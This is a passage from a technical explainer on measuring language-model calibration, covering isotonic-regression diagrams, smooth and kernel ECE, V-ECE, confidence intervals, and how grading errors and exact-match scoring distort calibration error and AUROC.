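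2. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, merge the two groups and replace both estimates with the average of their labels.
3. Repeat until the estimates never fall.

For the ten invented answers from the first section, the result is:

| Confidences | Labels | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60, 0.85, 0.88 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
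| 0.92, 0.95 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The diagram plots these estimates against confidence. Its flat stretches act as bins, but the data determine their number and position, so two researchers with the same answers get the same diagram. No non-decreasing curve has a lower Brier score on these labels.

The method also splits the Brier score into three parts. Let $S$ be the score of the original confidences, $S_C$ the score after replacing them with the CORP estimates, and $S_R$ the score of a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy. Then

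$$S = \underbrace{(S - S_C)}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(S_R - S_C)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{S_R}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

In the example, $S$ is 0.226, $S_C$ is 0.167 and $S_R$ is 0.240. Miscalibration is therefore 0.059, discrimination is 0.073 and uncertainty, which depends only on the labels, is 0.240.

For rain in Niamey, a leading European ensemble forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day. The split shows that poor calibration was the reason, since miscalibration was 0.066 and discrimination only 0.044. A statistically corrected version cut miscalibration to 0.018, but discrimination also fell, to 0.030. A purely data-driven forecast had almost the same miscalibration, 0.017, but much better discrimination, 0.056, a difference that a calibration measure alone would not have shown.

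The miscalibration figure is biased upwards in small samples because it uses the same labels to fit the curve and to measure the distance from it. In the ten-answer example, it is nearly three times the squared calibration error from three equal-width bins (0.059 against 0.0215), and the estimate for the lowest confidence rests on a single answer. For the same reason, the data used to fit an isotonic recalibration shouldn't be used to judge it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the recalibration's calibration error on that data is always zero.

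CORP diagrams come with bands that show sampling noise. For consistency bands, the software repeatedly simulates new labels as if the confidences were correct, refits the curve each time, and shades the middle 90% of the results. It can also draw confidence bands around the fitted curve. In simulations, both types of band had accurate or slightly conservative coverage. Both assume that answers are independent, which is doubtful when many questions concern the same document.

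The other weak point is the assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. In the earlier case, answers at 0.6 are right 80% of the time and answers at 0.8 are right 60% of the time. Isotonic regression merges the groups and estimates 0.7 for both, so the average gap comes out as 0.1, half the true 0.2. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that such violations appear as flat stretches in the diagram, so a reader gets some warning.

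Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP estimated the calibration curve more accurately than every binning rule they tried, at every sample size. Their comparison simulated only calibrated forecasts, so true accuracy always rose with confidence. The result is good evidence for using CORP when accuracy plausibly rises with confidence, but it doesn't cover other cases.

### Why ECE can jump

Even with unlimited data and no bins, ECE can jump when a model's confidences barely change, which many theorists consider a flaw. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. Now lower the confidence of every wrong answer to 0.499 and raise that of every correct answer to 0.501. Answers at 0.499 are never right and answers at 0.501 always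 are, so ECE rises to 0.499.

Binned ECE behaves just as strangely here. It is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because all the answers fall in the middle bin, but about one half with an even number, because 0.5 is then a bin edge.

It is less clear whether this matters in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) finds that binned ECE closely tracks a smoothed version that has no jumps on trained image classifiers. Similarly, breaking up tied confidences barely changed average ECE in Merdjanovska and colleagues' experiment with language models. The example is also extreme because it needs tiny differences in confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

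### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose a different target, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to a model's confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001, because setting every confidence back to 0.5 would calibrate them perfectly. Small changes in the confidences change the distance only slightly, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains.

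The distance to the nearest calibrated model is never larger than the true calibration error, because replacing each confidence with the real accuracy at that confidence always produces a calibrated model, and the average change is exactly the true calibration error. Another calibrated model may be much closer.

Confidences and labels alone cannot determine a model's distance from the nearest calibrated model. The calibrated model might give different confidences to two questions that originally had the same one, and whether it can do so depends on the questions themselves. Błasiok and colleagues prove that any measure based only on confidences and labels can, at best, determine the distance to within a quadratic range. For example, a measured value of 0.1 might correspond to a distance of the order of 0.1 or of 0.01.

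A small distance also doesn't guarantee good decisions. If the example is reversed, so that wrong answers get 0.501 and correct answers get 0.499, the distance is still at most 0.001, but a system that accepts answers above 0.5 would accept every wrong answer and reject every correct one. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen however small the smoothed error is. It proposes adding a little random noise to the confidences before acting on them, which limits the harm from such tiny differences. ECE gives a direct guarantee, because it bounds how much a decision-maker could gain by recalibrating. So the jump in ECE is a fault if differences of 0.001 are meaningless, but a useful warning if a system applies a sharp threshold near 0.5.

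### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, turn this theory into a measure with a matching diagram. It replaces bins with a weighted average that gives nearby confidences more weight:

1. For each answer, subtract the confidence from the label. A correct answer at 0.8 gives 0.2 and a wrong one gives −0.8.
2. At each point $t$ on the confidence scale, add up these differences, weighting each by a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred on $t$, and divide by the number of answers.
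3. Add up the absolute values of the results over the whole scale.
4. Adjust $\sigma$ until it equals the error that comes out of step 3.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 compute

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, z_i)\,(y_i - z_i) \right| dt,$$

where $K_\sigma$ is the bell curve, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight is lost at the ends. Widening $\sigma$ never increases the result, so step 4 has exactly one solution and the user has nothing to tune.

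In the example with confidences of 0.499 and 0.501, smooth ECE is about 0.02, which is above the 0.001 distance from calibration but far below the ECE of 0.499. In the example with 0.6 and 0.8, smooth ECE is about 0.12, while the true calibration error is 0.2. Smoothing therefore lets opposite errors at nearby confidences partly cancel, though less than a single wide bin does.

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE is at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. A smooth ECE of 0.10 therefore means the distance is between 0.0025 and 0.20. These worst-case limits are wide, and the measure's main practical advantage is probably that it is stable and needs no choice of bins.

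*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses smooth ECE for language-model answers, but fixes the smoothing width $\sigma$ at 0.05 to make the results more like those from bins of that width. This weakens the guarantee, because the distance from calibration can exceed the reported error by up to 0.05. It also makes the figures hard to compare with standard smooth ECE. The fixed width gives an equal or lower error when the standard value is below 0.05, because it smooths more, and an equal or higher error when the standard value is above 0.05.

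Błasiok and Nakkiran say that smooth ECE is not the best tool when a model uses only a few distinct confidences, as most models do when they state percentages, and that it is then reasonable to use one bin per value. The reliability diagram also doesn't show discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that this omission made it hard to choose between histogram binning and isotonic regression, which preserve different amounts of information.

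### Kernel and cumulative measures

Kernel calibration error compares pairs of answers. Its square is the average, over all pairs, of

$$(y_i - z_i)(y_j - z_j)\,e^{-\lvert z_i - z_j\rvert}.$$

If a model is overconfident around 0.9, the differences between correctness and confidence for two answers there tend to have the same sign, so their product is positive on average. If the model is calibrated, the products for pairs of different answers average to zero. Pairing an answer with itself gives a square, which is never negative, so leaving out these pairs removes the upward bias. Błasiok and colleagues recommend weighting the pairs with the Laplace kernel because it keeps the measure tied to the distance from calibration, which a Gaussian kernel used in the same way does not. However, the result can't easily be read as a gap in percentage points.

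They also suggest fixing binned ECE by shifting all the bin edges by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. This gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but with ten bins the added width is 0.1, which is too large for the bound to be useful for a well-calibrated model.

Cumulative measures sort the answers by confidence, keep a running total of label minus confidence, and divide it by the number of answers. On a plot, the result rises where the model is underconfident, falls where the model is overconfident, and fluctuates around zero if the model is calibrated. The largest distance from zero can serve as a summary.

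For the ten answers, the total ends at −0.01, the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence, and is never more than 0.065 from zero. Chance alone would give the final total a standard deviation of 0.13, so the plot shows no sign of miscalibration. The method needs no bins or smoothing, which makes it attractive for small samples. But stretches of overconfidence and underconfidence offset each other, so if the calibration curve crosses the diagonal many times, the total can stay close to zero even when the calibration error is large. Błasiok and Nakkiran add that cumulative measures lack the guaranteed link to the distance from calibration.

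### Intervals and tests

Any of these measures can be used to test for miscalibration. The test keeps the confidences,uses each one as the probability that a new label is "correct", and recomputes the measure over many such simulations. If few of the simulated values are as large as the real one, chance alone is unlikely to explain the measured error. For the ten answers, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.18 with the same three bins, so the measured 0.11 is no evidence of miscalibration. Lane notes that with enough data such a test will always reject perfect calibration, since no real model is exactly calibrated. An interval for the size of the error is therefore more informative.

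The common way to get a confidence interval for calibration error is the bootstrap, which resamples the answers with replacement and recomputes the error. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when the error is small, which is the case that matters most for a claim of good calibration.

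Their alternative starts from a debiased estimate of the squared calibration error. With a fixed number of bins, the estimate's standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a miscalibrated model but like $1/n$ for a calibrated one, which makes it harder to construct an interval. The method builds an interval from the miscalibrated case, adjusts it to exclude negative values, and adds zero if a calibrated model could easily have produced the estimate.

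With 15 equal-width bins covering 0 to 1 and a 95% interval, their formula adds zero to the interval whenever the estimated squared error is below about $1.64/n$ for $n$ answers. For 1,000 answers this threshold is 0.0016. Its square root is 4 percentage points, compared with 9 points for 200 answers. The internal probe from the end of the previous section has a squared error of about 0.0002 after subtracting the expected noise, well below its threshold of 0.0016.

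The interval relies on large-sample theory. It assumes that the calibration curve has no sudden jumps, that confidences cover the whole range, and that every bin receives many answers. Stated confidences that cluster on 90, 95 and 100 don't cover the whole range. The simulation test with one bin per value is safer for them because it doesn't depend on how the confidences are spread.

### V-ECE: estimating the error by trying to correct it

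*V-ECE* starts from the idea that a model's calibration error equals the improvement that the best possible recalibration would bring. For squared error, this improvement is the drop in Brier score. The paper contributes a score whose improvement equals the absolute calibration error, which ECE is meant to estimate.

The procedure divides the test answers into five parts. It fits a recalibration function $\hat g$ on four of them, uses it to predict whether accuracy in the remaining part is above or below each confidence, and rotates until every part has been held out. The estimate is

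$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sign}\big(\hat g(z_i) - z_i\big)\,(y_i - z_i).$$

Suppose answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 75% of the time, and $\hat g$ correctly predicts that accuracy is below 0.9. Each wrong answer adds 0.9 and each correct one subtracts 0.1, so the average is 0.25 × 0.9 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.15, which equals the gap between confidence and accuracy. If $\hat g$ had predicted the wrong direction, the average would be −0.15. Mistakes in $\hat g$ can therefore only lower the estimate on average, and the size of its correction doesn't matter as long as the direction is right.

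The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, but it defines them relative to 0.5. If answers given a confidence of 0.3 are right half the time, it counts the model as overconfident, because 0.3 overstates the chance that they are wrong. A reliability diagram would show the same answers above the diagonal, as underconfident.

*V-ECE* tested the estimators against known errors using 176 two-class classifiers of tabular data. A separate model learned each classifier's calibration curve, and the researchers drew new labels from that curve. The test sets held 915 to 10,177 examples, and the median true error was 0.012. Among estimators of the absolute error that were fitted and evaluated on the same data, most overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, while the V-ECE variants did so in 13% to 34%.

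V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators, but its advantage over the others depended on the measure. For squared error, the default version beat 14 of the other 16, including the debiased binned estimator. For absolute error, a variant with a simpler recalibration function did slightly better, and the default version was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. Estimators fitted on the test data were also better at ranking models by absolute error. The default version typically recovered 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error.

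These results come from mostly well-calibrated classifiers of tabular data and were measured against a fitted curve rather than the true one, so they may not carry over to language models. Equal-mass ECE remains a reasonable choice for comparing models on the same large test set. V-ECE is more useful for showing that a model is miscalibrated, because it rarely overestimates the error. A low V-ECE is weak evidence of good calibration, since the recalibration function may have missed the pattern of miscalibration. Showing good calibration requires an interval for the calibration error with a small upper end.

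### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Needs bins? | Main bias | Interval or test | Small samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE | Yes | Up from noise, down from wide bins | Consistency bars, simulation test | Poor without bars |
| Debiased squared error | Yes | Down from wide bins | Confidence interval | Wide interval, large-sample theory |
| CORP | Sets its own | Up from noise, down if accuracy falls with confidence | Consistency and confidence bands | Good for diagrams, poor for the miscalibration figure |
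| Smooth ECE | No | Up from noise, down from smoothing | Bootstrap, simulation test | Usable with a test |
| Laplace kernel error | No | None for the square if self-pairs are left out | Simulation test | Usable as a test |
| Cumulative sums | No | Up from noise, down when opposite errors offset | Simulation test | Good as a test |
| V-ECE | No | Down on average | None built in | Little evidence below about 900 answers |

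All of these methods assume that the correctness labels are right. Their bars, bands and intervals cover the uncertainty from sampling the questions, but not from mistakes in grading the answers. If a grader regularly rejects correct answers, a larger test set narrows the intervals but doesn't correct the error in the measured accuracy.

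## What does a wrong correctness label do to the measured calibration error?

A wrong correctness label changes the observed accuracy in its bin but not the confidence. Strict errors, which mark correct answers wrong, lower accuracy and so make a model look overconfident. Lenient errors mark wrong answers correct, which raises accuracy and can make an overconfident model look calibrated. The resulting error in ECE can't exceed the share of labels that are wrong.

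### The noise formula

Let $b$ be the grader's sensitivity and $a$ its lenient rate (one minus specificity). Assume class-conditional noise, which means that $a$ and $b$ are the same at every level of confidence. If true accuracy at confidence $z$ is $m(z)$, the grader accepts a share $b$ of the correct answers there and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, so observed accuracy is

$$b\,m(z) + a\,(1 - m(z)) = a + (b-a)\,m(z).$$

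The factor $b-a$ is $J$. Hanada and Futami use this formula for human annotators who label two-class data. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2026) gives a version for classifiers with $k$ classes, where noise replaces the true label with a random other class with probability $\epsilon$. Then $b = 1-\epsilon$, and $a = \epsilon/(k-1)$ because a wrong prediction counts as correct only if the replacement matches it.

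Suppose a model is calibrated, so that $m(z) = z$, and the grader has $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.80$. At confidence 0.9, observed accuracy is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.725, so the model looks overconfident by 17.5 percentage points. At confidence 0.5, observed accuracy is 0.425. At confidence 0.2, it is exactly 0.20, because the grader wrongly rejects 4% of the answers and wrongly accepts another 4%, and these errors cancel.

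The table compares this grader with two others. The model is calibrated throughout, so every difference from the first column comes from the grader.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Strict grader ($a$ = 0.05, $b$ = 0.80) | Even grader ($a$ = 0.10, $b$ = 0.90) | Lenient grader ($a$ = 0.30, $b$ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.82 | 0.885 |
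| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Each column plots as a straight line with slope $J$ on a reliability diagram. The line crosses the diagonal at $a/(a+1-b)$, where strict and lenient errors balance. This point is 0.2 for the strict grader, 0.5 for the even one and about 0.86 for the lenient one. The model looks underconfident below the crossing and overconfident above it.

The size of the false calibration error therefore depends on the model's confidences as well as on the grader. With the strict grader and unlimited data, a calibrated model has a measured error of 0.085 if its confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.175 if they are all 0.9. Wrongly rejecting correct answers raises the measured error most for accurate, confident models, because they have the most correct answers to reject.

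Confidences and labels alone aren't enough to tell whether the measured calibration error comes from the grader or the model. The calibrated model scored by the strict grader produces the same data as a model with true accuracy $0.05 + 0.75z$ scored by a perfect grader. Telling these cases apart requires outside information about the grader's error rates, which would also let us solve the formula for $m(z)$.

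### Hidden overconfidence, and recalibration that does harm

A lenient grader can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives answers with confidence 0.8, but only 60% of them are right. The grader accepts all the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. Observed accuracy is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the measured gap is zero even though the true gap is 0.2.

These false readings matter most when someone uses them to recalibrate a model. Recalibration moves confidences towards observed accuracy, so wrong labels can cause it to introduce a real calibration error. Penso tested this with three networks that classify chest X-rays, replacing 20% of the labels used for recalibration with other classes chosen at random. The networks were about 66% accurate, so by the formula, observed accuracy should fall by just under 13 percentage points.

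Before recalibration, the networks' calibration error on clean test labels, measured with 15 equal-mass bins, was between 1.9% and 4.6%. Temperature scaling on clean labels brought it to about 1.5%. Temperature scaling on noisy labels raised it to about 12%, close to the predicted fall in accuracy. The scaling worked as designed, but it matched the networks' confidence to their accuracy on the noisy labels instead of the clean ones.

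Hanada and Futami found the same kind of harm on four tabular datasets, where they simulated two to four error-prone annotators per example. Temperature scaling on the annotators' averaged labels raised ECE, measured against the original labels, on all four. On the mortgage dataset HMDA, ECE rose from 0.064 to 0.153.

### Why more answers don't help

Adding answers to a bin reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't reduce the bias from grading errors that occur at a fixed rate. With the strict grader, 100 answers at confidence 0.9 give an observed accuracy of about 0.725, with a standard error of 4.5 points. With 10,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.45 points, but the expected accuracy is still 0.725. A test for miscalibration is then more likely to reject this calibrated model, because the same gap between confidence and accuracy is larger relative to the standard error.

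Debiased estimators have the same problem, because they correct for sampling noise but not for wrong labels. In that bin of 100 answers, the squared gap between confidence and observed accuracy averages 0.0326, of which 0.0020 is sampling noise. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0306, whose square root, 0.175, still includes the error from the wrong labels.

Hanada and Futami prove that the error of a noise-corrected ECE is at most the sum of three terms, which account for binning, sampling and mistakes in the annotators' assumed error rates. Using uncorrected labels amounts to assuming that the annotators make no errors ($a = 0$ and $b = 1$), so the third term becomes the larger of their two real error rates. For the strict grader, that term is 0.20, regardless of the test set's size.

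Using several graders can reduce the bias, depending on how their labels are combined and whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three graders each have $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.80$, and err independently. A majority vote accepts 89.6% of correct answers and 0.7% of wrong ones, which raises observed accuracy at confidence 0.9 from 0.725 to 0.807 and removes nearly half of the bias. Averaging the three labels removes none of it, because the average has the same expected value as a single label, 0.725.

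If the three graders rely on the same incomplete answer key, they will tend to reject the same correct answers, so voting will change little. Hanada and Futami prove that, under class-conditional noise, a majority vote gives the right accuracy at every confidence level only if it accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. A large panel of independent, mostly reliable graders would come close to this, but repeated calls to one language model probably wouldn't, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

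### A limit on the damage

The noise formula needs an assumption about how errors arise. There is also a bound that needs none. Write $\tilde y_i$ for the recorded label of answer $i$ and $y_i$ for its true correctness, and fix the bins in advance. A bin's contribution to ECE is the absolute value of its total label minus its total confidence, divided by $n$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in m}(y_i - z_i)\Big|.$$

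Replacing $y_i$ with $\tilde y_i$ changes the quantity inside each absolute value by the sum of $\tilde y_i - y_i$ over the bin, divided by $n$. Two absolute values never differ by more than the quantities inside them do, so

$$\lvert \text{ECE}_{\text{recorded}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{true}}\rvert \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in m}(\tilde y_i - y_i)\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert \tilde y_i - y_i\rvert .$$

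Each term in the last sum is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the right-hand side is the share of wrong labels.

Two earlier examples reach this limit. When the lenient grader accepted half of the wrong answers at confidence 0.8, 20% of the labels were wrong and ECE fell from 0.2 to zero. In the ten-answer example from the first section, changing one label in ten raised ECE from 0.11 to 0.21. The change in ECE is often smaller, because the middle expression counts only net errors. If a bin has three strict errors and three lenient ones, its measured accuracy doesn't change.

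Given the share of wrong labels found in a spot check of the grader, the bound gives a range for ECE on true labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong and measured ECE is 0.08, then ECE on true labels, with the same answers and bins, is between 0.03 and 0.13. If measured ECE is 0.02 instead, the range is 0 to 0.07. When comparing two models, the uncertainties add up, so with 3% wrong labels for each, a difference in ECE of less than 0.06 could be due entirely to grader errors.

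The bound applies to equal-width bins, equal-mass bins and one bin per stated value, since none of these methods uses the labels to set the bins. It doesn't apply directly to the monotonic sweep, where a wrong label can also change the number of bins. The same bound holds for smooth ECE, because each answer's bell curve has a total weight of one.

RMS calibration error is more exposed. If $e_m$ is the share of wrong labels in bin $m$, the same argument, applied to a weighted root-mean-square, gives

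$$\lvert \text{RMS}_{\text{recorded}} - \text{RMS}_{\text{true}}\rvert \le \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,e_m^2}\,.$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong in every bin, RMS calibration error can change by at most 0.05, the same limit as for ECE. If all the wrong labels fall in one bin that holds 5% of the answers, the limit rises to √0.05, or about 0.22. A grader that fails badly on one small group of answers can therefore distort RMS calibration error by far more than its overall error rate.

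### AUROC shrinks but keeps its order

Wrong labels affect AUROC differently. Let $\alpha$ be the share of truly correct answers among those labelled correct, and $\beta$ the share of truly correct answers among those labelled wrong. Draw one answer from each group. Under class-conditional noise, a mislabelled answer has the same distribution of confidence as any other answer of its true kind, so there are three cases:

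1. With probability $\alpha(1-\beta)$, both labels are right, and the first answer has the higher confidence with probability AUROC.
2. With probability $(1-\alpha)\beta$, both labels are wrong, and that probability is 1 − AUROC.
3. Otherwise the two answers are both truly correct or both truly wrong, and the probability is one half, with ties counted as half.

Adding these up gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{recorded}} = \tfrac12 + (\alpha-\beta)\big(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac12\big).$$

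*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this in slightly different notation. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) derives it as a special case of a result about training losses.

If half the answers are correct and each label flips at random with probability $p$, then $\alpha = 1-p$ and $\beta = p$, and the formula becomes AUROC × (1 − 2$p$) + $p$. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives this version for language models. With 5% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes a measured 0.77.

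The assumption of balanced classes matters a lot here. In general, if $q$ is the model's true accuracy and $r$ its observed accuracy,

$$\alpha - \beta = J\,\frac{q(1-q)}{r(1-r)}.$$

One of the models that Ielanskyi and colleagues tested answered about 94% of questions correctly on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. At that accuracy, flipping 5% of the labels gives $\alpha - \beta$ = 0.54, and a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.66. Wrong answers are so rare that nearly half of the answers labelled wrong are correct ones that the grader mislabelled.

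Confidence methods applied to the same answers with the same labels share the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so every AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor. If $J$ is positive, the order of the methods stays the same apart from sampling noise. Santilli and colleagues call AUROC "noisy but unbiased" when grading errors are independent of confidence. This is true of the order, but the measured AUROC is too low for any method that does better than chance.

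Wrong labels can change how different models rank by AUROC. Suppose one model has 50% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.78, and another has 94% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80. If 5% of the labels are flipped, the first model's measured AUROC falls to 0.75 and the second's to 0.66.

Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two confidence methods by calibration error, even when both are scored on the same answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right. One method gives every answer a confidence of 0.90, and another gives every answer 0.75, so their true calibration errors are 0 and 0.15. With the strict grader, the measured accuracy is 0.725, so the measured errors are 0.175 and 0.025, and the second method wrongly appears much better calibrated.

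Hanada and Futami observed such a reversal with real human labels. They used CIFAR-10N, which adds three labels from different people to each CIFAR-10 image, and scored a model's probability that an image shows an animal rather than a vehicle. Recalibrating the model to the annotators' average responses lowered its ECE against those responses from 0.028 to 0.0045, but raised its ECE against the original CIFAR-10 labels. This shows that ordinary annotators can make enough mistakes to reverse a conclusion about calibration, although it is a single comparison on an easy task and treats the original labels as the truth.

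### When grading errors depend on confidence

Real graders may make more mistakes at some confidence levels than at others. This can happen when a feature of the answer, such as its length, affects both the grader and the confidence. The rates $a$ and $b$ then vary with $z$, and the reliability diagram of a calibrated model may no longer be a straight line. If a grader's only errors are rejecting 40% of the correct answers given with confidence 0.6, the point at 0.6 falls to 0.36 and the point at 0.9 stays in place. The bound on ECE still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on where the errors fall.

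AUROC loses its main advantage when the grader's errors depend on the model's confidence. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it assigns confidence 0.9 to a random half of its answers and 0.6 to the rest. True AUROC is 0.5. A grader that wrongly rejects 40% of the correct answers at 0.6 and none at 0.9 raises measured AUROC to 0.60. If it instead rejects 40% of the correct answers at 0.9 and none at 0.6, measured AUROC falls to 0.40. The grader can make an uninformative confidence signal look useful or harmful, and its errors affect each confidence method differently.

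Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a formula for labelling errors that depend on the answer, in which the distortion grows with the share of mislabelled answers and with how differently the method ranks them. However, the derivation assumes that when two answers are both correct or both incorrect, either is equally likely to rank higher. This assumption fails in the example above, where the mislabelled correct answers all have low confidence, so the formula probably understates the distortion.

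*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more reassuring result: for a broad class of noise that varies by example, a method that learns the best possible ranking of the noisy labels, given enough data, also learns the best ranking of the true ones. But the guarantee covers only optimal rankings, and evaluations usually compare imperfect ones.

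Santilli and colleagues found that the AUROC ranking of eight confidence methods depended on which of seven graders they used. If grading errors were independent of confidence, changing the grader would rescale every method's AUROC but keep their order the same, apart from chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by picking the most favourable grader for a method. Perplexity, which is based on average token probability, was among the top three of 14 methods in 12.5% of their question-answering comparisons when they averaged over several language-model judges, and in 44% when they used the grader most favourable to it.

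Some of that gain is luck, since picking the best of several noisy results inflates the score. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, and averaging over four judges roughly halved it. But the rankings also differed by type of grader, with word-overlap measures favoring one order and most judges another, which chance alone wouldn't explain. The class-conditional noise model is therefore useful for a first estimate of the bias's direction and size, but it is a poor basis for trusting a ranking of confidence methods.

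## How do exact match and looser string matching distort calibration results?

Exact match rejects many correct answers, which lowers measured accuracy and makes models look more overconfident than they are. Looser string matching rejects fewer correct answers but accepts some wrong ones, and its mistakes often depend on the answer's length. Many confidence methods also depend on length, so string matching can change which method looks best.

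### One question under four graders

String-matching graders compare the words in an answer with those in the answer key, usually after converting both to lowercase and removing punctuation. Exact match requires the two strings to be identical, while containment only requires the reference to appear in the answer. Token F1 counts shared words in any order and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). ROUGE-L calculates the same mean from the longest sequence of words that both strings contain in the same order, with or without gaps. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

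One TriviaQA question asks which actor won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Philadelphia Story*. Suppose the answer key contains only "James Stewart".

| Answer | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was James Stewart who won that year" (correct) | Wrong | Right | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Stewart, James" (correct) | Wrong | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Jimmy Stewart" (correct) | Wrong | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |
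| "James Cagney" (incorrect) | Wrong | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a cut-off of 0.3, token F1 and ROUGE-L accept the full sentence, but they also accept "James Cagney", a different actor. With a cut-off of 0.5, they reject the sentence but still accept "James Cagney". No cut-off can separate "Jimmy Stewart" from "James Cagney", because their scores are the same. If the answer key included aliases, exact match would accept "Jimmy Stewart" but still reject the sentence.

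Exact match and looser string matching remain common ways to grade answers. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) defined correctness as exact match "for simplicity", and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lists exact match as the established criterion for question answering. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5.

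### Changing the grader changes ECE more than AUROC

Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token-probability confidence and tested how much the choice of grader mattered. Switching from their default grader, a form of containment, to exact match lowered accuracy by 0.106 on average across 15 model-dataset combinations.

When token probabilities were measured after a bare question, token confidence was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was always above it. By lowering measured accuracy, exact match therefore brought it closer to token confidence and further from stated confidence. The difference between the two methods' ECEs shifted in favour of token confidence in all 15 cases, by 0.181 on average. The difference in AUROC shifted by only 0.033.

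When Kim and Kang measured token probabilities after the prompt that had produced the answer, both methods were overconfident. Exact match then made both look worse by similar amounts, so the difference in ECE between them changed by only 0.005. A stable difference between two methods therefore doesn't show that either ECE is accurate. Kim and Kang had no human labels, so their experiment shows that the choice of grader affects measured calibration, but not which grader is more accurate.

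### Exact match can favour the wrong confidence method

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared exact match with human labels in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* to test whether exact match would lead a developer to choose the wrong way of assigning confidence. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B, answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-open (real Google searches) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts), then stated the probability that each answer was correct.

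The candidates were the raw stated confidence, token confidence for Qwen, recalibrated versions of both, and a constant. The recalibration methods were Platt scaling and isotonic regression. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fit the recalibrated versions to exact-match labels on 107 questions.
2. For each combination of model and dataset, choose the candidate with the lowest Brier score under exact match on another 48 questions.
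3. Freeze the choices and test them on 90 further questions, which gave 180 answers.

Human annotators then judged 141 of the 180 answers correct or incorrect. Nearly all the others were refusals.

On those 141 answers, exact match made the chosen methods look 0.239 Brier points better than raw confidence. Under human labels, they were 0.103 points worse, with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.166. The result had the same direction in five of the six model-dataset combinations, but each combination had only 20 to 27 answers, and only one had an interval that excluded zero.

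The reversal occurred because exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Measured accuracy was therefore 48%, when true accuracy was 82%. Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, and others failed to match because of faults in the answer key. Feng and colleagues audited answers to 52 questions and found 11 questions with partly wrong reference lists.

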